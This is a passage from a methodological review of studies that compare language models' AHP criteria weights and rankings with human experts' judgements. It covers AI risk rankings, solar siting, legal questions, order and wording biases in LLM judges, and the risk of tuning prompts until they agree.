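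This doesn't show that any of the chatbots counted. A chatbot that actually judged privacy the most important challenge, then jobs, then ethics, could produce the same weights. Other mechanical patterns would fit less well. But the counting matrix has a CR of about 0.02, lower than that of any of the four chatbots, so the chatbots' good consistency is no evidence that they based their judgements on the content.

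The academics saw the same fixed list, so its order could also have helped privacy reach first place in their ranking. Order can't explain much of the rest, because they ranked governance third although it was last on the list. The chatbots' ranking differed most from the academics' on governance. Because the list had only one order, the data cannot separate a low opinion of governance from the effect of its position.

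Shuffling the list would have helped separate a real preference from an effect of list order. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2025) describes how to test for this effect by giving a model the same items several times in random order and calculating Kendall's coefficient between the resulting rankings. A low average means that the order of the list affects the ranking. Even with just one extra run using the reversed list, the case for a real preference would have been much stronger if governance had moved to the top of the list and still ranked at the bottom.

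### One answer from each chatbot

A single run is not a very reliable indication of what a model usually answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and which of four causes would be most likely. Kauk made each request five times, with the causes in a new random order each time. The reliability of the probability estimate was 0.54 for a single run and 0.85 for the average of five, on a scale where 1 means no variation between runs. All five runs named the same main cause in only 72% of cases.

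An AHP matrix is a different task, and its 15 linked judgements could be more or less stable than one probability. Srđević collected only one matrix from each chatbot, so the study could not measure this. A second run might have reversed the chatbots' ranking of ethics (0.110) and resource limits (0.101), which have nearly equal weights.

Four chatbots are also not equivalent to four independent experts. In Kauk's study, the models' estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published expert polls. If Srđević's chatbots drew on much the same texts, adding more chatbots would help little, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

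### What the list and the panel leave out

Both groups could rank only the challenges on the list. Srđević notes that none of the academics objected to the choice of challenges, but they had received a finished questionnaire and were only asked to compare its items. ChatGPT had helped choose the items it later judged. This makes the list more likely to reflect how chatbots usually divide up the subject, though it doesn't by itself favor one order over another.

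The models' priorities depend on the list they are given. In Kauk's study, 88% of the models' answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Kauk asked about extinction, so this is compatible with Srđević's result. But a reader who saw only Srđević's study might conclude that chatbots rank privacy above every other danger from AI, when loss of control was not on the list.

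The results also depend on which people are asked. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 specialists in late 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They rated 24 risks by the harm they expected within five years. The five they rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Loss of privacy was not in the top five, either in these ratings or when the specialists chose their three greatest concerns.

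The specialists' answers don't refute those of Srđević's academics, because the academics had a different list and no five-year limit. Rankings differed by question even within the Delphi study, where overreliance on AI came eighth among the specialists' greatest concerns but twentieth by expected severity. One reason may be that each specialist chose from all 24 risks when naming concerns but rated severity only for the risks they knew well. A chatbot could therefore match one of the panel's rankings of AI risks but not another.

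### The author's explanations and policy advice

Srđević suggests that the academics put privacy first because of cyberattacks, surveillance and the protection of personal data. These reasons are plausible, but the academics gave only numbers in the questionnaire, so the study can't test them. Srđević attributes the chatbots' higher ranking of economic disruption, their second choice, to AI's potential to disrupt labour markets and cause unemployment. But that is as much a reason for people to take economic disruption seriously as it is for chatbots, so it can't explain why the chatbots ranked it higher.

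The policy conclusions start from the ranking of governance, which the academics placed third and the chatbots last. Srđević infers that governance frameworks must allow for AI systems that set priorities differently from people, and warns of risks in healthcare, criminal justice and finance. But the chatbots' answers to a questionnaire about society don't show how a system would behave when it reads a scan or assesses a loan, since neither task requires it to decide whether regulation matters more than unemployment. And if the chatbots ranked governance last because of its place in the list, the ranking isn't evidence of their priorities.

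Srđević also recommends transparency, human oversight and continuous monitoring for bias, arguing in part that the chatbots' priorities did not reflect the diversity of human perspectives. The study compared two group averages, which can't show whether the chatbots' answers covered the range of human opinion. There are good arguments for oversight that don't depend on this experiment. OwnYourAI goes further, calling the disagreement about governance "critical for enterprise AI deployment", and speculates that AI platforms may not perceive the importance of governance as people do. It then offers companies a four-phase plan for introducing AI.

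For future work, Srđević proposes including more participants, chatbots and challenges, and perhaps having people and chatbots evaluate each other's opinions. More challenges would make the correlations more informative, and more participants would make the weights more precise. But if every participant still received the same fixed list, it would still be hard to separate participants' preferences from the effect of each challenge's position in the list.

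## Criteria weights set by models and by specialists in energy, law and other fields

Srđević's academics knew about AI but did not specialise in its risks, and nobody had to act on their ranking. Other studies have compared models with specialists in a particular field on narrower decisions, such as where to build a solar plant. Most of these studies compared the final choice or rating rather than the weights. This is a looser test, because many sets of weights can lead to the same choice.

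### Weighting the criteria for a solar plant

*Large language models as virtual experts?* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) compared the AHP weights that six models and ten regional experts gave to 14 criteria for choosing the site of a solar power plant. The criteria covered the solar resource, the terrain, environmental constraints and connections to infrastructure. The prompts cast the model as a panel of experts, asked it to reason step by step (chain of thought), or gave it minimal context. The expert-panel prompt worked best, and in the best configuration the model's weights correlated at 0.838 with the experts' consensus.

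The correlation of 0.838 is strong, but it is the best result from many combinations of model and prompt, so it is probably partly due to luck. Someone who picked a model and a prompt in advance should expect a lower figure. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only fourteen criteria. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.95.

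Memduhoğlu and colleagues describe the result as approaching the usual level of agreement between experts. That level depends on whether an expert is compared with another expert or with the experts' average. If any two experts' weights correlate at 0.6, for example, an eleventh expert's weights would correlate at about 0.75 with the average of the ten, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each expert. Averaging raises a model's correlation in the same way, so the fair benchmark is how well each expert correlates with the average of the other nine.

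The models also erred systematically, giving topography too little weight and infrastructure connections too much compared with the experts. Repeating the question reduces random errors but not this kind of bias. Memduhoğlu and colleagues present their framework as a testbed for studying how models decide, not as a replacement for experts in high-stakes energy decisions.

### How a close match can still choose the wrong site

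An invented example shows why the pattern matters. A planner has two possible sites, a flat plateau far from the electricity grid and a steep hillside next to a substation. Each site has a score from 0 to 10 on six criteria, and its total is the sum of each score multiplied by the criterion's weight:

| Criterion | Experts' weight | Model's weight | Plateau's score | Hillside's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
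| Sunlight | 0.35 | 0.35 | 8 | 8 |
| Slope | 0.20 | 0.10 | 9 | 4 |
| Distance to the grid | 0.15 | 0.23 | 4 | 9 |
| Land use | 0.12 | 0.12 | 6 | 6 |
| Protected areas | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |
| Distance to roads | 0.08 | 0.10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total with the experts' weights** | | | **7.00** | **6.75** |
| **Total with the model's weights** | | | **6.54** | **7.19** |

The two sets of weights correlate at 0.84, about the same as in the real study, but the plateau ranks first under the experts' weights and the hillside ranks first under the model's.

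Only the criteria on which the sites differ affect the choice. The plateau is five points better on slope and five points worse on distance to the grid. With the experts' weights, it gains 5 × 0.20 and loses 5 × 0.15, which puts it 0.25 ahead. With the model's weights, it gains 5 × 0.10 and loses 5 × 0.23, which puts it 0.65 behind.

The experts and the model both give sunlight by far the largest weight, which raises the correlation more than any other criterion does. A model can easily reach a high correlation this way, but planners already know that a solar plant needs sun. Sunlight also does little to separate two sites in the same district, because they get much the same amount. Across the other five criteria, the weights correlate at only 0.23.

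The same errors would be harmless if the plateau were also nearer the grid, since it would then win with any weights. So a planner can't judge from the correlation alone whether a model's weights are good enough, because that also depends on the sites. A planner who knows that models tend to underrate slope can move some weight from infrastructure to slope, and needs real experts for the decision if that changes the winner.

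### Legal questions with known answers

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, tested whether AHP helps models answer legal questions. They built a data set, LEGAL-AHP, from questions in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. Its tasks are to identify what type of trademark a word is, decide whether a judge's action is ethical, determine which body of law governs a contract, identify the function of a paragraph in a court decision, and decide whether a privacy policy clause is relevant to a question.

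The human panel consisted of ten pairs of master's students in law. Each pair worked on two of the five tasks, producing 20 sets of annotations. For each question, a pair agreed on three to seven criteria, compared them on the 1 to 9 scale and calculated the weights. The pairs practised on 450 questions with guidance from a specialist in decision methods, then annotated 75 more.

Even after this training, Han and colleagues removed 12 of the 20 sets because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. This left 60 questions on four tasks, with no annotations for the privacy task and only one pair's work for the court paragraphs. The remaining annotations are therefore more coherent than a typical pair of students would produce. The paper calls them expert annotations, although students made them.

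Han and colleagues then gave the 60 questions to four small models released in 2023 and 2024. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples. In the AHP versions, the model received instructions for the whole procedure in one prompt, went through it in three steps, or worked as several agents, copies of the model with different roles. Either the researchers defined the agents' roles or a coordinating agent created them automatically. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched LegalBench's:

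| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.3 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| AHP in one prompt | 66.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 78.3 |
| AHP in three steps | 43.3 | 43.3 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Agents with fixed roles | 36.7 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Agents created automatically | not tested | not tested | 65.0 | 81.7 |

AHP improved on the ordinary prompt in only two of 14 cases, both with GPT-4o-mini, which gave three and five more correct answers out of 60. The gains came mainly from the court paragraphs, where its score rose from 7 out of 15 to 11 and 12. On trademarks, its score fell from 11 to 9 and 10. Llama 3 and Mistral got worse with every version of AHP, in some cases by 25 points or more. The weaker models probably failed to follow the long procedure, as Han and colleagues suggest.

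The students' majority answers matched LegalBench's on 50 of the 60 questions, and GPT-4o-mini's best result was 49. The students did better on trademarks (13 correct against 10), while the model did better on court paragraphs (12 against 9).

Han and colleagues never compared the model's weights with the students', so these results don't show that the two weight criteria alike. One of the trademark questions concerns the word "Salt" on packages of sodium chloride. The mark is generic, and someone who gives most weight to originality will reach that answer as surely as someone who gives most weight to the link between the word and the product. Weights make no difference when one answer is best on every criterion. Two people with identical weights can also disagree if they score the answers differently.

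The study's other results suggest that accuracy and human-like criteria can come apart. Han and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 30B, pick which of three AHP methods had produced criteria closest to the students'. For Llama 3, the three-step method won on 53 of 75 questions, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 68.3% to 43.3%. For GPT-4o-mini, the three-step method won 40 times and the single prompt only 13 times, although the single prompt gave more correct answers. (The test picks the closest of three lists, so the winner could still be far from the students'.)

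GPT-4o-mini agreed with the students' answers 80.0% of the time with the single prompt and 69.3% of the time with automatically created agents, the method that did best against LegalBench. Both percentages fit a total of 75 questions, so they apparently include the discarded privacy task. Han and colleagues don't report this agreement for the ordinary prompt, so it is unclear whether AHP brought the model any closer to the students.

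GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 also ordered the top ten universities from each of two published rankings. With automatically created agents, Kendall's coefficient rose in two cases and fell in two. The largest change was for Qwen2.5 on the *U.S. News* ranking, from 0.38 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini's gain on the QS ranking, from 0.38 to 0.42, came from ordering one more of the 45 pairs correctly.

### Ratings that models learn to copy

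Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025) claim in *One for All* that their models performed as well as human experts, but they did not ask the models for weights. The models read a short record and chose one of a few ratings, such as "good" or "poor", for a supplier, a customer's satisfaction or a location's air quality. The models were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Sonnet and three small open models, all long superseded.

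With only a description of the task, the models were right about 60% of the time. On the stricter F1 score, which balances how many of a model's labels are correct against how many of the true cases it finds, GPT-3.5 and Claude averaged about 0.50. Worked examples helped most. They raised Claude's F1 on suppliers from 0.52 to 0.72, but it fell to 0.62 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models, training them further on examples from the task. With 500 examples, the F1 scores reached 0.92 to 0.99.

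Whether this is expert level depends on where the correct answers came from. The customer data are synthetic, and the correct answers for suppliers came from a formula that combined AHP weights with a standard scoring method. A supplier's record has only 400 possible combinations of categories, so a model could learn much of the formula from 500 examples without learning anything about suppliers.

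The formula is also questionable. It gives a profitable supplier 28.97% and a heavily loss-making one 1.88%, so higher numbers evidently mean better performance. But it gives a late delivery 7.46% and an on-time delivery only 4.45%. A model that rated punctual suppliers higher would lose marks, and the fine-tuned models scored well partly by learning not to rate them higher. The weak baseline may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the models' judgement.

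Wang and colleagues also tried giving the models the weights, and found that examples then improved the scores more. This is useful for an organisation that has already settled its weights and wants them applied to thousands of cases, though people still have to set the weights.

In a 2025 study, Park, Oh and Gao fine-tuned models on documents from a particular field and had them build AHP hierarchies, the trees of criteria and sub-criteria that come before any weighting. They compared the results with hierarchies made by human experts for assessing the management of agricultural enterprises. The models also had to propose complete hierarchies without being given the criteria. According to Han and colleagues' summary, the models aligned with expert judgement even when the task was incompletely specified. Agreement on the hierarchy is useful, but two experts can accept the same criteria and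 still weight them in opposite ways.

### Virtual experts without a human panel, and with one

*Enhancing Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis with AI* (Svoboda and Lande, 2024) was an early proposal to replace the whole panel of human experts. Svoboda and Lande used GPT-4 in ChatGPT to create seven virtual experts, each with a name, a career and a personality. The task was to protect a company's data centre from social engineering, in which attackers trick employees into giving away access. The virtual experts suggested criteria, voted on which to keep and filled in more than 200 comparison matrices. Svoboda and Lande put the cost at about 4 US dollars, compared with an estimated 700 dollars for seven human experts working two hours each.

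The study had no human panel. Its only comparison with people is a remark, backed by one citation, that the winning option, training all employees, agrees with the general consensus of experts. The study also cites its low consistency ratios as evidence, but these show only that the answers are consistent with one another.

GPT-4's criteria weights were odder than its choice of training as the best option. It gave the most weight (0.264) to service level agreements, which are contracts that promise things like a certain response time. Awareness of social engineering ranked fifth of the seven criteria, at 0.120, even though the task was about social engineering. A human security panel might have disagreed with those weights and still chosen training. Svoboda and Lande therefore showed that GPT-4 could carry out the procedure cheaply, but not that it could stand in for the experts.

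Several later studies did include people. *The AI-driven Decision-Making (AIDM) Framework* uses GPT as a set of virtual experts to choose a manufacturer's suppliers, and a comparison with human experts' judgements supported its reliability. In *Karar Verme Karmaşıklığının Çözülmesi*, a Turkish study of hiring, the AI's choices largely matched those the company had already made. Both results are encouraging for routine decisions. But a comparison with a company's past choices measures how well a model imitates them, and a model that matches them will also repeat any mistakes.

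*Large Language Models as Data Sources* (2025) had GPT-4 score climate policies on several measures of quality of life. The researchers then used these scores to rank the policies with TOPSIS, a standard method that orders options by how close they come to an ideal one. The result roughly agreed with a ranking from their own informed assessment. They recommend using GPT-4's scores, after some vetting, as a starting point for deliberation, a modest use that rough agreement can support.

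In *LLMs-Based Weighting for MCDM*, Deniz (2026) used eight prompts to ask ChatGPT to weight the six criteria of the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index, which include customs and infrastructure. The prompts gave ChatGPT the role of a supply chain director or an academic, modelled on the human experts in an earlier AHP study. Deniz reprints that study's weights, so the two sets can be compared directly, but does not calculate how well they match.

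When ChatGPT answered directly as the academic, its weights had a correlation of 0.87 with the human experts' weights. When it answered as the same academic in a series of steps, the correlation was −0.54. The human experts gave infrastructure the highest weight, 0.213, while ChatGPT gave it the lowest, 0.08, when answering in steps. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on six criteria and one set of weights per prompt, but a researcher who tried only one prompt could have reported a strong match or a reversal, depending on the prompt.

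### Which criteria do models misjudge?

Models are good at naming criteria. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), decision analysts with decades of experience, tested ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the choice of an electric car for up to €35,000 in Slovenia. Both chatbots produced a long, well-organised list of criteria within about a minute. The analysts consider this the most important contribution of language models to such decisions, one that can save days or weeks of work.

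They are more doubtful about preferences. They argue that a model generalises its preferences from the many sources in its training data, while a decision should reflect what the people making it want. A buyer can correct the model by asking it to give a criterion more weight, but only if they notice a problem. An ordinary buyer's priorities may be close to the model's, but someone who lives at the end of a steep mountain road has needs that the average source does not mention.

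This could explain the errors in the solar study. The models' training data almost certainly covered slope, which is a standard criterion in the literature on solar sites. But general texts can't show how much slope matters in one region, where experts may have seen projects fail on difficult ground. If so, models make more errors on criteria whose importance varies from place to place than on criteria that nobody writes about. The regional experts may instead have overrated terrain. Comparing weights can't show which explanation is right, but the costs and output of finished plants might.

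Models may also be weak on social criteria. *Large Language Models to Support Socially Responsible Solar Energy Siting in Utah* (2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5, Google Bard and Microsoft Bing in early 2024. All three named sunlight, available land and nearby transmission lines. Bing stressed infrastructure and rarely mentioned the local community or fairness, while ChatGPT paid more attention to permits and the environment. None could pick a best site by itself. Earlier research cited in the study found that accounting for public preferences could shrink the land suitable for solar plants by up to 78% in some regions, so leaving them out can greatly change the answer. The chatbots are now very old, and the study counted how often each factor came up, which is not the same as its weight.

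Wu and colleagues, whose method for weighting hotel criteria came up earlier, argue that virtual experts that rely only on their training produce generic and superficial criteria. They propose deriving the criteria from documents about the decision. For a solar plant, these might include soil surveys, planning decisions and minutes of public meetings. Such documents should help with recorded local facts, but they can't supply unwritten knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of which slopes turn to mud in spring.

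There is still little evidence for any of these explanations, and scarcity of text can't explain every gap. Plenty has been written about AI governance, yet Srđević's chatbots ranked it last, perhaps only because it came last on the list. A better test would be to have experts in several regions weight the same criteria, then have a model do so with and without documents about each region. If the model lacks local information, the documents should bring its weights closer to those of each region's experts. If the weight on slope stayed low everywhere, a general bias in the model would be the more likely cause.

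## How wording, item order and assigned roles change a model's ranking

When Deniz changed the prompt, the model's ranking went from closely matching that of human experts to partly reversing it. The study obtained only one set of weights per prompt, so we can't separate the prompt's effect from chance. Controlled experiments separate the two by changing one part of a prompt, keeping the rest fixed and repeating the question.

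### Wording

Rewording a question can change its meaning. A risk can be important without being urgent, so a good judge might rank the same risks differently by importance, urgency and harm. Saeri and colleagues' specialists similarly ranked overreliance on AI differently by concern and by severity. Researchers have mostly tested rewordings that should not change the answer, so it is still unclear how much a model's ranking changes when "important" is replaced with "urgent" or "harmful". Until someone measures this, a fair comparison has to give the model and the panel exactly the same wording.

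Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, altered questions from US opinion surveys in five ways that shift people's answers in a known direction. For example, people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey offers, and they answer differently when a question says "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". Nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation answered each version 50 times. No model shifted in the human direction on all five changes, and every model changed its answers significantly in response to typos, which don't affect people. Chat models, which developers train further on human ratings, reacted less than the underlying base models to the changes that sway people. But where both kinds of model reacted to typos, the chat models' shifts were 81% larger on average.

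Later tests also found differences from people. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. Their answers in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some current models still lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". A researcher who asks "Is safety more important than cost?" may therefore get a different ranking from one who asks "Which is more important, safety or cost?", and survey designers' knowledge of how people answer won't correct the difference.

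### The order of two texts

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models judge pairs of summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, with each pair shown in both orders. They first made the summaries equally long, because the longer one had been winning 74% of the decided comparisons. When the models had to choose a winner, GPT-OSS-120b picked the summary in the same position both times, and so reversed its choice, in as few as 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in up to 53%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

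The judges usually favored the summary next to the article. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 times as likely to pick the first summary twice as to pick the second twice. With the article below, it was 3.6 times as likely to pick the second twice as the first twice. The pattern held in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, and the exception involved GPT-4o-mini. The position that GPT-4o-mini favors also varies between other studies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second summary in 83% of the comparisons where order affected its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer shown won in 21 of 29 questions. A correction for order bias based on one task may therefore increase the bias on another.

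More recent judges still change their verdicts when the order of the answers changes. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Swapping the two answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 31.4% of cases on average, and in 24.4% for the best judge. The answers were hard to rank because they were almost identical, but the judges could call a tie. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a more extreme judge that chose the first response more than 99% of the time.

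Neither Zarei and colleagues nor Ai and colleagues showed the same people each pair in both orders, so there is no human rate to compare with these figures. Order does affect people, who tend to favor options near the top of a written list, as Tjuatja and colleagues note. But *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes the human effects as generally modest, whereas reversing the answer scale moved its small model's average answers by about 0.20 of the scale's length, or 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale.

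Zarei and colleagues reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44–65% by letting judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion before choosing. Part of this gain comes from judges declining to choose, because "equal" in both orders counts as consistent. Asking in both orders and averaging also removes much of the effect of order, but the model's preferences can still differ from people's. Ai and colleagues compared preferences among four placements of an advertisement in an answer, using a Bradley-Terry model that included a term for order. When the advertisement was labelled "sponsored", placement at the end of the answer scored 0.846 based on Claude Opus 4.6's choices and 0.364 based on people's. With no preference, each placement would score 0.25.

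### Labels and answer scales

The letters labelling the options can affect a model's answers, as can the options' order. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models favored the option labelled "A", even when it wasn't at the top of the list. After the researchers averaged over all possible orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options. Such a model's answers most resemble those of whichever group is most evenly divided, so researchers could easily mistake this resemblance for shared opinions.

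How consistently a model answers across question formats can depend heavily on how researchers extract its answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models answer political questions with the options written out or lettered, and in original or reverse order. They measured agreement across the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two sets of answers. For the largest models, with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when the researchers took the answer from the probabilities of the first piece of text, and 0.74 when software made the model write out one of the valid options. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, kappa reached only 0.18 with the second method.

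In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one side scores consistently higher than the other. Agreement between the students' and the models' average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

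The dip in human–model agreement on the 0–10 scale may come from the human raters rather than the models. The models agreed with one another slightly more on that scale than on the others, while agreement among the six male students fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836. The men's agreement with the models fell by 0.088 and the women's by only 0.026. With so few raters, this is weak evidence that 0–5 is the best scale in general, and on the MT-Bench items 0–10 did best. The study is better evidence that scores on different scales aren't interchangeable. When the same model scored all of MT-Bench on all three scales, its scores agreed across scales at only 0.74 on average, compared with about 0.95 for spotting toxic text, a task with clearer answers.

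### Roles and languages

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that telling a model it is an expert mostly improved its performance or made no significant difference. Irrelevant details in the role did more damage, though similar details in a questionnaire would hardly affect a human specialist's judgement. In the worst cases, adding such details to the role lowered a model's performance by almost 30 percentage points.

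*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts with and without a role on 1,140 questions covering 38 kinds of expert. The overall differences were small. Roles made the answers seem more expert and better structured, but also less readable and less direct. They helped most in advisory fields such as medicine. Assigning a role can mislead anyone who judges a virtual expert by its prose, because the answer can sound more like a specialist's without being any better.

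These experiments measured answer quality, not whether a model's weights match a panel's, and the expert-panel prompt worked best in the solar study. A role can plausibly help by indicating whose priorities the model should imitate, but it can't supply experience that the training data lack.

The language of the texts affects a model's judgement more than the language of the question about them. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some models did little better than guessing. When the question and only one of the answers were in English, most models favored the English answer. Because the correct answer was known, this preference was an error rather than a matter of taste. A study that compares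 texts in several languages should therefore translate them into one language first, though translation may change their quality.

### Reasoning first, or answering everything at once

Asking a model to reason before it answers has mixed effects. In Ahnert and colleagues' three voting surveys, it slightly lowered the match with individual people, by 0.010 to 0.023 on the F1 score, but on questions about social change it raised the match by 0.037. Reflection made Zarei and colleagues' judges more consistent when they could also answer "equal", but more consistent judges do not necessarily agree more with people.

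A related choice is whether to put all the questions in one prompt. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, had models answer eight questions from two psychological scales at once, one scale at a time, or one question at a time. The choice made a significant difference on only one of five measures of fit with people. An AHP matrix might be more sensitive, because a model that fills in all 15 cells at once has its earlier answers in context and can keep the later ones consistent with them. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which combines the two approaches, the model compares each pair separately, in both orders, and is shown its other judgements only if the matrix fails the consistency check. A direct comparison of whole matrices with separate pairs would be easy to run and useful to anyone who uses AHP with models.

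### Free text instead of numbers

When models answer rating scales directly, their answers tend to vary too little. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on two workplace questionnaires and found that the median model's answers had about half the spread of people's. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, argue that asking for a number causes the problem. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers with particular demographic traits and say how likely they were to buy 57 personal care products, which 9,300 people had already rated. When the prompt required a number from 1 to 5, the models typically answered 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5.

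In their alternative, semantic similarity rating, the model first writes a short answer in its own words. A separate embedding model turns this answer into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating. The similarity between the answer's vector r and a reference statement's vector a is the cosine of the angle between them:

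similarity = (r · a) / (|r| |a|).

The five similarities become probabilities for the five ratings, so an answer close to the reference statement for 4 counts mostly as a 4. The results for GPT-4o were:

| How GPT-4o answered | Similarity to people's distribution of ratings | Share of the attainable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A number | 0.26 | 80% |
| Free text, which another copy of the model rated | 0.72 | 85% |
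| Free text, rated by semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |

The middle column is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so identical distributions score 1. The last column compares the products' average ratings, with the correlation between two halves of the human sample as the ceiling.

Maier and colleagues conclude that many reported failures are artefacts of how researchers asked. The table supports this for the distribution of ratings, since the model and products stayed the same. But some of the added variety comes from the method itself, because it assigns each answer probabilities for several ratings. Even a panel whose members all wrote the same sentence would seem to disagree. When the researchers removed the demographic traits from Gemini's prompt, similarity to the human distribution reached 0.91, but the share of the attainable correlation fell from 92%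 to 50%. Choosing a prompt by the distribution alone would therefore have favoured the one that was much worse at ranking products.

The mapping also adds new choices. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, found that reference statements in everyday language gave the intended rating 29 percentage points more often than statements in formal survey language. In one example, the five similarities ranged only from 0.812 to 0.895, so Vera Pichardo rescales them to run from 0 to 1 before converting them into probabilities. A constant then sets how strongly the conversion favors the closest statement. In that example, lowering the constant from 0.20 to 0.15, two values the study used, makes the closest statement about 100 times as probable as the runner-up, up from about 30 times. The method was also less accurate than having Claude rate the answers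 directly. On 69 test answers, it gave the intended rating about two thirds of the time, compared with 87% for Claude.

Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?*, tested the method separately with GPT-4o and 461 American buyers of soft drinks. The ratings varied more than the numbers GPT-4o gave directly, but they varied less than people's and were too positive. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, instead asked four models for the probability of each possible answer. The models still predicted individuals no better than the best simple statistical baseline. Chen and colleagues did not test semantic similarity, so their result doesn't directly refute Maier and colleagues. Together, the studies suggest that better elicitation partly corrects the narrow spread of ratings but leaves other errors.

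### Trying prompts until one agrees

A researcher who can choose the model, wording, role, scale and method of reading the answer can make hundreds of defensible prompts. Cummins calls this freedom analytic flexibility and measured it with 252 combinations of model, settings, demographic detail and question grouping. Among 85 people, belief in a just world correlated at 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. In the models' answers, that correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One GPT-3.5 set-up came close, at 0.24, but raising its temperature, which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

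The human figure is uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. Random halves of the human sample typically differed from each other by 0.24, about as much as the models differed from a half (0.26). Cummins therefore also repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 study, which used patterns of association among answers to a large US election survey. The original study's match with the human pattern was 0.72. With 500 respondents and 53 usable combinations, Cummins got matches from 0.23 to 0.84, so someone who ran only one combination could have called the method a success or a failure, depending on which one they ran.

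If researchers choose the prompt after seeing the human data, agreement will almost certainly look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts each produce a random ranking of six items. Each ranking has an 18% chance of correlating with the experts' ranking at a Spearman coefficient of at least 0.49, the figure for Srđević's chatbots. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. A single random ranking reaches 0.83 only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten does is about 26%. Real prompts resemble one another, so ten of them give fewer than ten independent chances, but the bias is in the same direction.

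The remedy is to fix the prompt, model version, settings, number of runs and measure of agreement before anyone sees the experts' answers, ideally in a public registration. Researchers who need to tune the prompt can do so on one part of the human data and test the result on the rest. When Cummins tried this in the study with 85 people, the best set-up missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the half used to choose it, but by 0.381 in the other half. In the election study, which had more people, the match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. A calibration sample therefore has to be fairly large, which reduces the savings from using a model.

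### A shuffling design for six items

Suppose a city wants a model to weight six criteria for a waste plant: safety, cost, noise, traffic, smell and jobs. The prompt contains a list of all six, then a question about one pair. The order of the list and the order within the pair could both affect the answer, so the design has to vary both.

For the list, the researcher draws one random order and moves the top item to the bottom five times, which gives six orders. Reversing each of them gives six more. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) uses the same kind of balanced set to test order effects. Each criterion appears twice in each position and comes before every other criterion in half the lists. However, the same criteria mostly stay next to each other, so a second random starting order is worth adding if the budget allows.

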